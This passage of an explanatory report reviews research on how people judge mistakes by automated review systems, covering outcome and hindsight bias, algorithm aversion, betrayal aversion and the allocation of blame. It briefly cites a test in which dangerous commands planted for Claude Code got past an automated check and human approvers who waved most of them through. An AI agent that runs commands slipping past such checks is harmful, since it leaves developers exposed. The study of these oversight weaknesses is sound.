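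Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) confirmed the basic result in a much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which gave 692 online participants one version each of the heart operation. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed, a larger gap than in the original. But the replication used only this scenario, and every participant knew the outcome, so it can't show whether failure lowered the ratings or success raised them. This matters for review queues because their successes go unnoticed. If success accounts for most of the gap, the gap overstates how much a visible failure would lower people's opinion of a queue.

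The replication also makes it less clear that "bias" is the right word. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. Most of the replication's online participants thought outcomes should count. Only 44 disagreed, and even they rated the decision higher after a success.

Outcomes can be fair evidence of a decision's quality when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, as Baron and Hershey accept. Members of the public who hear about a miss rarely know the score, the threshold or the number of similar cases, so they can reasonably suspect a bad system. Outcome bias becomes the better explanation if they learn those facts and still base their judgement on the result. Even then, applying these experiments to automated review is an extrapolation, because the participants were judging people.

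### Named victims and statistics

When a missed post comes to light, its victim may be identified by name and photograph, but no one can identify the people protected by the software's stopping 82,000 additional harmful posts in the ten-million-post example. Psychologists have argued for decades that people respond more strongly to an identified victim than to a statistic.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that people gave more when the victim had already been determined, even if they learned nothing else about that person. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people $5 each and asked for donations to relieve hunger in Africa. People who read about one little girl gave an average of $2.83, and people who read statistics gave $1.17. When the researchers explained this effect before asking for donations,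 gifts for the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics barely changed. If that carried over to review errors, teaching people about the effect might make them care less about the victim of a miss without making them care more about the people the software protected.

But the donation result has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one replication attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which failed. The estimated effect was zero, with an upper bound of 0.3% of the variation in responses. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no advantage for charitable appeals about one victim over appeals about many.

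Identifying a victim may affect people's feelings more than their donations. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, it changed emotional responses in three experiments but did not increase willingness to donate in any of four, and it reduced willingness in one. Anger might matter more than generosity after a review failure, and Small and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones. This is thin support for the idea that a named victim explains a loss of trust in software, since the charity experiments did not involve a reviewer.

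### How a stored score looks afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. It differs from outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, which Baron and Hershey found even when they held the odds constant. Automated review can leave more evidence to reinterpret in hindsight, because software can store a score for every case, while a hurried moderator may record only the decision.

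Suppose Bluesky's classifier gave a self-harm photograph a score of 0.95, just below the threshold of 0.96, and the photograph was shown without a warning. Afterwards, the log would seem to show that the system had calculated a 95% chance of self-harm and did nothing. But the log would not show the harmless photographs with the same score, and the score might not be a probability.

Radiologists have long faced a similar problem with old scans. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who said that once an abnormality has been pointed out and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. In an automated review queue, a stored score or mark points out the missed item in the same way.

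High scores are common among missed cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 38% of interval cancers had scores in the top tenth at screening. A patient's lawyer could present such a score as a warning that the clinic ignored. However, most high scores come from healthy women. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* drew on 129,385 examinations with 947 cancers, including 208 interval cancers. The top 5% of scores would cover about 6,470 examinations. Even if these included all 947 cancers, about 85% of those high scores would be false alarms.

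The detail in the log also matters, because a score alone doesn't show whether the software marked the right spot. Of the 18 cancers that took a median of 239 days to surface, 10 had an intermediate or elevated AI score, but the software had marked the right spot in only 3 of those 10. In the other 7 it had marked a different part of the breast, so acting on those marks might have led to a biopsy of healthy tissue.

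Some misses don't look obvious even in hindsight. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined 119 mammograms from women later diagnosed with interval cancer and found no abnormality in 69%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a review of 46 cases, radiologists classed 17% as clear misses, 41% as truly negative, and the rest as showing only minimal signs.

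Experiments with mock jurors come closest to testing how a stored AI result affects judgement. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people considered hypothetical malpractice cases. In a case about a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had flagged it. Hindsight doesn't account for all of that increase, because a radiologist who overrules a warning has a decision to justify. How much justification it is fair to expect depends on how often the software gives false alarms.

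The recorded procedure also affects how people assign blame. In an experiment with 282 mock jurors, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perision*, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismissed it. Nearly 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. Some radiologists now write down why they disagree with the software, according to Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, and some institutions keep permanent records of what the AI found.

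In both experiments the defendant was a person who disagreed with software or made the same mistake as the software. Neither experiment tested an operator whose software scored a harmful post just below the threshold, so applying the results to that operator is an inference.

Information about error rates may help the operator, as it helped the radiologists. When both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did so if they learned the AI's false omission rate (the share of cleared cases that are abnormal). For the software in the ten-million-post example, that rate is about 0.1%, or 10,000 misses among 9.9 million cleared posts. An operator can give such a figure only if it has looked for its own misses.

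## How trust changes when people see a machine make a mistake

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. People sometimes do this even after watching the algorithm outperform the human, so an operator that publishes a good error rate may still lose users after a visible mistake. The evidence is narrower than the term suggests, because people often trust algorithms until they watch them perform. Experiments have also had mixed results on whether a machine loses more trust than a person who makes the same mistake.

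### Betting on a model or on oneself

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. The 361 people in Study 1 played business school admissions officers in a university laboratory. They read real applicants' details, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted each applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same data.

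The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on 10 more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentile points of the true result. A reanalysis of the study's data, *An example data analysis*, gives the number who chose the model.

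| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Seeing the model perform reduced support for it by about 40 percentage points, while seeing their own errors hardly affected people's choices. These results compare different groups of people, but random assignment makes the comparison fair.

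The model was slightly more accurate than the participants. In the group that saw both perform, its forecasts missed by an average of 23 points and the participants' own by 27. Someone who guessed the 50th percentile for every student would have missed by about 25. Participants who had not seen the model perform thought that about 47% of its forecasts would fall within five points, but only about 18% did. Those who saw the model perform were therefore right to lose confidence in it, but they mistakenly kept confidence in their own forecasts, only 14% of which came that close. When asked afterwards, those who had seen both estimated that the model's forecasts came that close more often than their own (37% against 32%), yet 69 of the 90 had bet on their own.

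The other four studies varied the set-up:

- In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers tried three pay schemes. People still tended to avoid the model, most of all when the scheme paid for any forecast within 20 points, which made the task feel easier.
- Studies 3a and 3b moved online, with 410 and 1,036 participants, and used a task on which the model was far better. People ranked US states by how many airline passengers had departed from them, and made nearly twice as much error as the model. They then bet on a single forecast that paid $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.
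- In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and another participant instead of themselves.

Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it in all four studies that varied what people saw. Across all five studies, 83% of people who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues analyzed only these people, the effect remained significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but not in 3a.

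The effect was probably much smaller on the airline task. In Study 3b, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63% chose it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55% if they had. That is a difference of eight points, compared with 40 in Study 1, although this subgroup already thought well of the model. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) reports two further forecasting experiments in which aversion disappeared as the AI's error shrank or the human's grew.

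Participants in these tasks saw every forecast the model made, good and bad, so they had a fair sample of its work. But the public hears mostly about a review queue's failures, so trust could fall further than it did in the laboratory.

### Before the first error

In the control group of Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 1, nearly two-thirds of people preferred the model. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that other researchers often miss this and cite the work as showing a general distrust of algorithms. In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues found the opposite among people who had not seen an algorithm's past performance.

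Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards advice. If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 150 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and changes the guess to 156.5, they have moved halfway, so the weight given to the advice is 50%. Every participant got the same advice, and only its label changed. People gave it a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The gap was similar for predictions of a song's place in the charts (37% against 21%) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (38% against 26%). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, they expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

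Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task without showing anyone's past performance. Participants chose the model 88% of the time when the alternative was another participant's judgement, and 66% when it was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore people's attachment to their own opinions. This difference matters for review queues because most users are choosing between software and somebody else's judgement, while a moderator or radiologist may be choosing between software and their own.

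Logg and colleagues gave 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public advice on questions such as whether Britain would trigger its exit from the EU by a certain date. The professionals relied less on advice than the public did, whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, this made their forecasts less accurate than the public's.

The two sets of experiments are compatible, since Logg and colleagues studied trust before an error and Dietvorst and colleagues studied it after one. But seeing an error doesn't always reverse the preference. Logg and colleagues cite Dijkstra (1999), in which people still agreed more with an "expert system" than with a person after seeing the system err.

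Two large reviews suggest that the task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI, by a small margin of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and did not think the decision needed tailoring to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and resist it for tasks such as medical diagnosis and job interviews.

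Review queues involve both kinds of task. Screening ten million posts looks like fraud detection, but an appeal by someone who has lost an account looks more like a job interview. If these comparisons hold, the same user could want software to screen posts and a person to hear appeals.

In the other review, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) covered 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that the aversion is changing quickly and often depends on how researchers test for it. Averages like these combine people who have seen an AI fail with people who haven't, so they can't show how much trust people lose when they see an error.

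### Why a machine might lose more trust

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) attributes this idea to Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) and adds that people more readily excuse equivalent human mistakes. On this view, a machine's error shocks people in a way that a person's does not.

The airline task partly supports this explanation. Before seeing any forecasts, people in Study 3b expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states perfectly, and it placed 6. They also expected to place 17 perfectly themselves, and placed 2. Seeing the model perform halved people's expectations of it, and seeing their own forecasts halved their expectations of themselves. In Study 3a, people who had watched the model said on average that it had done about as well as they expected. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* offers more direct evidence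 against the explanation. Its participants turned away from an AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human, not merely because it did worse than they had expected.

In another experiment, however, people kept to their own forecasts even though they believed an algorithm would do better, because the researchers had told them that it usually fell short of their performance goal, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. Critics would apply the same unfair test to a review queue if they demanded that a platform's software miss nothing but never asked how much its moderators miss.

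A different explanation is that people think machines can't learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, told 200 people about either a psychologist or an algorithm, each with a record of judging personality traits correctly 80% of the time. On a seven-point scale, people rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.8 and the algorithm's at 4.5. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (5.0 against 4.6).

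In a further study, Reich and colleagues told some of 400 participants that accuracy had risen from 60% to 80% over the year. This raised trust in the algorithm from 4.5 to 5.0, the same as trust in the psychologist, which didn't change. Beliefs about learning therefore seem to explain most of the gap, which was only about half a point to begin with. These beliefs are partly right, because moderation software will probably repeat its mistakes until an operator retrains it on them, whereas a moderator might remember an embarrassing case the next day.

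Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people like forecasters who are occasionally perfect. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Suppose a person's displeasure is the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half has a higher average error, 4.5, but causes an average displeasure of only (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5, so this person would choose the human.

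According to Chicago Booth, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as the task became more uncertain, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. That belief can't explain the earlier results, because participants in Study 3b thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, whether or not they had seen it perform. The theory is also hard to apply to a review queue, where a decision to pass a post is right or wrong and can't be nearly right. It might apply to the total number of misses, in which case the first public miss would reduce trust the most and the tenth would have little effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

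How harshly people judge a machine's mistake may also depend on who they think normally makes the decision. Tariq and Koehler (2025) described decisions that went wrong to 1,199 people in two studies. Participants judged an algorithm's error more harshly than a human's when told that humans normally make the decision. The difference was much smaller when they were told that algorithms normally do. People should therefore be less angry at a spam filter than at software that has just replaced a team of moderators, even if both make the same mistakes.

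These explanations could all be true. The evidence for each comes mostly from small differences on rating scales or from choices about small sums of money, and none of it comes from people who had been harmed by the error they were judging.

### Obvious mistakes and chatbots

The kind of mistake may matter more than whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman reported four experiments in a 2026 conference paper, *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. They define a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. In an estimation task and in a reasoning task with a language model, blatant mistakes put people off more than mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. In both tasks, people avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the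 algorithm.

If that holds up, part of the apparent prejudice against machines is a reasonable response to blatant mistakes. Someone who can't check most of an adviser's work has to judge it by the parts they can check, and an adviser who gets an easy part wrong may be getting the hard parts wrong too. In a direct replication of an influential earlier study, Müller-Trede and colleagues also found evidence that blatant mistakes had contributed to the original result. But their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it's unclear how similar the reactions to people and machines were.

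Whether a mistake looks blatant also depends on who is looking. The commands planted in Anthropic's test of Claude Code were all clearly dangerous, so any that the automated check let through would look inexcusable in a news story. Yet the testers had approved nearly all of the planted commands.

An experiment with diagrams seems at first to contradict the finding on blatant mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

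The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants saw the intended diagram next to the result, so they could spot a failure on a complex diagram about as easily as one on a simple diagram. The two findings can both be true if trust depends on how easily people recognise an error rather than how easily they could have done the task themselves.

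The bids also suggest that people can react too little to errors. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A bidder who expected those failure rates to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Raising the failure rate from 10% to 50% should therefore have lowered bids by 20 cents, but it lowered them by only 6. Participants' doubts about their own ability to write the instructions may explain some of this. Every group saw at least one failure, so Anthis and colleagues couldn't measure how much the first error lowered bids.

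In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI advisers with the same record of errors. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced, and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. The adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions discussed, and always disagreed with the participant on the fifth.

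| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Agreed with the AI on the fifth | Agreed with the human on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

The AI lost 35 points, while the human lost 6, a drop small enough to be chance. This gap alone doesn't show that people punish machines more, because the AI started with more trust to lose. On the first question, before any adviser had a record, the AI persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Even with a bad record, it persuaded people about as often as the human with a perfect one.

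It isn't clear that participants judged machines by a different standard, either. The researchers didn't tell them whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to the AI recognised it, but those who talked to a human did no better than chance at identifying their adviser, and their guesses made no clear difference to whether they agreed with it. The human advisers wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's and often defended correct answers with invented facts. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may therefore have given the human advisers little credit for being right, which would leave those advisers with little trust to lose.

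Feedback mattered most, because people who never learned that the AI was wrong went on trusting it. In another of their experiments, the AI argued for a wrong answer to the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among participants who had been told the correct answers as they went, 67% accepted the wrong answer from an AI that had been right four times, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

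A review queue whose misses stay hidden can probably keep a reputation it doesn't deserve. An operator that looks for and publishes its own misses may end up less trusted than a worse competitor that doesn't.

### False alarms and misses

Research on people who work with alarms separates the effects of misses from those of false alarms. Forecasting experiments can't show which does more damage, because they count a forecast that is too high and one that is too low as the same kind of error. The alarm research distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn that the alarm often sounds when nothing is wrong, and misses should reduce reliance, because people learn that it can stay silent when something is.

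In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students perform a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system for failures. An automated aid warned them of failures, but some versions were prone to false alarms and others to misses. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

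A likely reason is that operators notice every false alarm, which interrupts their other work, but notice a miss only if they check the system independently. Someone who has answered a string of pointless alarms may also conclude that the whole device is faulty and stop trusting it when no alarm sounds. The study was small and used student participants, so it is evidence that false alarms can do broader damage, but weaker evidence that they always do.

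This result seems to conflict with the idea that a miss is the most dangerous error for an automated review queue, but the conflict eases because people inside and outside the organisation see different errors. A moderator who reviews flagged posts sees every false alarm that reaches the queue and almost none of the misses, because the software has already cleared those. A journalist or a regulator is more likely to hear about a miss. Operators may therefore think the software flags too many posts, while the public may think it misses too many.

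If a platform lowers its flagging threshold after a public miss, the extra false alarms may lead moderators to clear flags without much thought and miss some of the additional harmful cases the system catches. The risk is greatest where harmful cases are rare and nearly every flag is a false alarm, as in the RARE25 contest. A doctor who had dismissed the last 24 flags might well dismiss the next. Similarly, Anthropic's testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands after they had answered many harmless requests.

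### When the protector does the harm

Some of the strongest reactions are to protective devices that cause the harm they should prevent. Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in *Betrayal Aversion*, asked people to choose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. The second cut that to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. The second was safer, with a total risk of 1.01%, but most people chose the first. They made similar choices about smoke alarms and vaccines. When the device didn't cause the extra 0.01% risk, most people chose the safer option.

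These people accepted nearly twice the risk of death to avoid a small chance of betrayal. Their preference is hard to defend if only surviving the crash matters, but it makes more sense if they also care about who or what causes a death. Many people, for example, judge a bodyguard who attacks a client more harshly than one who fails to stop an attacker.

In a review queue, betrayal aversion mostly concerns false alarms. When a filter misses a threatening message, the recipient is usually no worse off than she would be without a filter. But if she posts screenshots of the threats to ask for help, and the software mistakes them for abuse and closes her account, the system meant to protect her has harmed her. If people react to this as they did to the air bags, they may prefer a filter that lets through more abuse to one that occasionally punishes victims.

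A miss can also feel like a betrayal if someone took less care because the filter was there. A developer who stopped reading each command before running it because an automated check was on has more reason to feel wronged than one who never had a check. Applying Koehler and Gershoff's findings to either case is an extrapolation, because they asked people about products that could kill their users, and people made their choices before anything had gone wrong.

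### How much error people say they will accept

Surveys can measure tolerance for error directly, though few use the same terms for people and machines. For *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold and colleagues (2023) used the same terms for both when they surveyed radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital, after software for grading arthritis in knee X-rays had misclassified its first patient there. On average, staff said they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

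By those standards, software that was wrong 9% of the time would be unacceptable, while a colleague who was wrong 11% of the time would be fine. A stricter limit on software is defensible because one program may read every scan in a hospital, and staff may not know what kinds of mistake to look for. But the survey covered a single department that had just seen the software fail, so the gap could partly be a reaction to that failure.

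People's tolerance for mistakes also varies with the setting. Besanson and Todeschini (2026), in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, analysed answers that 170 people gave in September 2024. About 24% said accuracy was extremely important in the AI tools they used at work, and 9% said the same of tools in their personal lives. The shares who said either "very important" or "extremely important" were 67% and 33%. People may therefore stop using a tool at work over the kind of mistake they would forgive in a recipe.

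The survey provides little evidence of how many errors people would tolerate. Besanson and Todeschini asked how important accuracy was, not what error rate was acceptable, and let each respondent decide what "accurate" meant. They didn't ask about human colleagues. Even when researchers ask for an acceptable error rate, the answers may have little to do with current performance. In the airline study, people with no experience of the task expected to do far better than they did, so humans would also have failed to meet a standard based on what these people believed humans could do.

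## Who is blamed for a machine's mistake, and how blame shapes managers' choices

Losing trust in a system is different from blaming someone for its mistakes. A user can stop relying on a filter without being angry at anyone, and a court can hold a company liable for software that the court still expects to work well. Blame affects whether managers adopt automated review because they expect to answer for its mistakes. Experimental results differ on whether people blame machines more or less than they blame humans, largely because the experiments cover different kinds of harm.

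### Physical harm and unfair treatment

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave 5,904 Americans short scenarios describing something that either a person or a machine had done. They assigned the versions at random, and 150 to 200 people judged each one. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000, and a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the town for certain and trying to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, people rated the algorithm's decision as more harmful and less moral than the same decision by a politician, although they thought both equally intentional. When the decision-maker took the safe option, people gave the two about the same moral ratings.

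To look for a general pattern, the researchers fitted a formula to more than 27,000 responses, with wrongness, harm and intention each on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula lets the effect of harm on wrongness depend on how intentional the act seemed:

effect of harm, machines = 0.345 + 0.303 × intention

effect of harm, people = 0.182 + 0.513 × intention

When an act looks wholly unintentional, going from no harm to extreme harm makes people judge a machine's act 0.35 worse and a person's only 0.18 worse. When it looks fully intentional, the figures are 0.65 for the machine and 0.70 for the person. The two effects are equal at a perceived intention of about 0.78. Hidalgo and colleagues summarize this by saying that people judge machines by outcomes and humans by intentions, though they call that a simplification. They also admit that the model behind these figures rests on a "heroic assumption",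 because people's ratings of harm and intention also changed with whether the actor was a machine.

Misses in a review queue are almost always unintended, so this pattern predicts that people will condemn a miss by software more than one by a moderator. It also suggests that outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey measured in judgements of people, could be stronger in judgements of machines.

The result is reversed for discrimination. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues analysed the reactions of 770 people to a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener kept giving female applicants low ratings. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 when the screener was an algorithm and 73 when it was a human resources specialist, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People also thought the algorithm was less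 prejudiced (59 against 75), and this belief statistically explained essentially all of the difference in outrage.

The researchers first tested 240 people, found no significant difference and then recruited more, a practice that can produce false positives. But the result held after a correction for this, and five further experiments found the same effect. It was largest (0.80) in a sample of 122 people and smallest (0.26) in a sample of 1,503 people in Britain, so the true effect is probably nearer the lower figure. In other experiments in the series, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, and gave the company less credit when an algorithm had reduced gender inequality.

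The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hidalgo and colleagues also found that, in stories about hiring and school admissions, people judged humans more harshly than machines for unfair treatment. People judged machines more harshly mainly in stories about physical harm.

If the results carry over to review queues, people would judge software more harshly than a moderator for missing a threat that ends in an injury. But if posts from one ethnic group were wrongly removed more often than others, people would be less angry if a filter did it than if moderators did. The people the filter silenced might then struggle to get anyone to act, since outrage is often what makes an organisation fix such a problem.

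### Failures that spread to other systems

One algorithm's failure can also make people expect errors from unrelated algorithms. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about government benefits. In the first, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care in Arkansas fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the cut, and others that a person had. The first group then rated how likely a different algorithm was to miscalculate benefits in Kentucky, and the second group rated a different person. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations.

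Across the main experiments, the gap ranged from about a third to two-thirds of a standard deviation, and it appeared even among people who worked or had trained in technology. Longoni and colleagues propose that the gap arises because people think algorithms are all much alike. On average, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.6 out of 7, and the similarity of people doing it at 4.5. When the researchers told participants that different contractors had trained each state's algorithm and that the algorithms had little in common, the gap nearly vanished (4.6 against 4.5).

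After reading about a failed algorithm, people also said they were less willing to apply for benefits or consumer protection from another agency that used one, by 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations. The largest spillover effect came from a story about a police department that had tried to prevent child abuse. Trust in a second department averaged 2.5 out of 7 if it used an algorithm for the same work and 4.0 if it used a person.

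Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so there is no comparison group to show what people would have expected of the second algorithm otherwise. Part of the gap may therefore reflect doubts they already had. That is especially likely with child abuse, where many people might distrust even software with a spotless record. But in several experiments the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were wrong, which should have brought expectations closer together, and the gap remained. The gap also disappeared when algorithms seemed different from one another, which counts against a simple dislike of machines.

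The reputation of a review queue's operator therefore depends partly on other companies' mistakes. When another company's system has just failed, an operator with a good system has a reason to explain how its own differs, if it really does.

### The person next to the machine

Many queues combine software with a human reviewer, so both can miss the same case. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar arrangement in cars. In its stories, a car kills a pedestrian while one driver controls it and a second monitors and can take over. Either driver may be a human or a machine.

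In some versions, the first driver is doing the right thing when the second wrongly takes over and swerves into the pedestrian. People blamed the second driver, the only one to err, whether it was a human or a machine. On a 100-point scale, making the mistake added 63 points of blame in the first study and 56 in the second. Being human rather than a machine added only one or two points, which could be chance.

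In other versions, both drivers err, the first by heading towards the pedestrian and the second by failing to step in. People blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first study and at least 13 in the second. Most of the difference arose because people blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human. A fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian scored 76 for blame. The machine's score fell to 60 when a human was also supposed to be watching the road, and to 49 when the human was the main driver.

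People rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the result. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and five. But an ordinary review queue is more like the first two studies, because the software clears a harmful case and a person who could stop it fails to.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts largely blamed on the operators. A valve had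 stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

A later example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on a phone. But Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had assigned only one person to watch a machine that rarely needed help.

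Human oversight also protects the reputation of the software. In another experiment, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that the second state's algorithm would make only an initial calculation and a person would make the final decision. This removed the spillover, and participants rated the likelihood of errors at 4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for an algorithm working alone and 4.6 for a person working alone.

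A human approver may therefore make people trust a system more and blame it less, whether or not the approver catches anything. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, adding the testers' approval to the automated check would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, which is almost no gain in safety. The approval could still do a great deal to protect the operator by shifting blame to whoever clicked "approve". Although this is an inference from stories about cars and benefits offices, it would give operators a clear incentive to require human approval.

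In a lawsuit, patients accuse the American insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care. The company's defence is that the software only guided its staff and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. How much the human review matters depends on how often reviewers disagreed with the software and what happened to them when they did.

### Following the software or overruling it

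How much blame a human reviewer gets also depends on what the software advised. Brown University described a mock-jury experiment about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56% of jurors sided with the patient. That share fell by about six points when the AI had missed the bleed too, a drop small enough to be chance, and rose by about 18 points when the radiologist had overruled the AI's warning. If q is the chance that the software had flagged a bleed the radiologist missed, the expected share siding with the patient is roughly 50% + 25% × q, which is higher than 56% once q exceeds about a quarter. Good software would flag far more than a quarter of bleeds, so the experiment suggests that using it makes a miss harder to defend on average. The radiologist may still face fewer lawsuits overall, because many of those flags should prevent a miss.

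Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". That would explain why learning the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. Bernstein told AJMC that knowing the error rate also made jurors more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. That makes sense, because radiologists routinely have to dismiss flags when most of them are false alarms.

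In the follow-up experiment, a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result got less blame, but the experiment covered only a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI had missed the abnormality.

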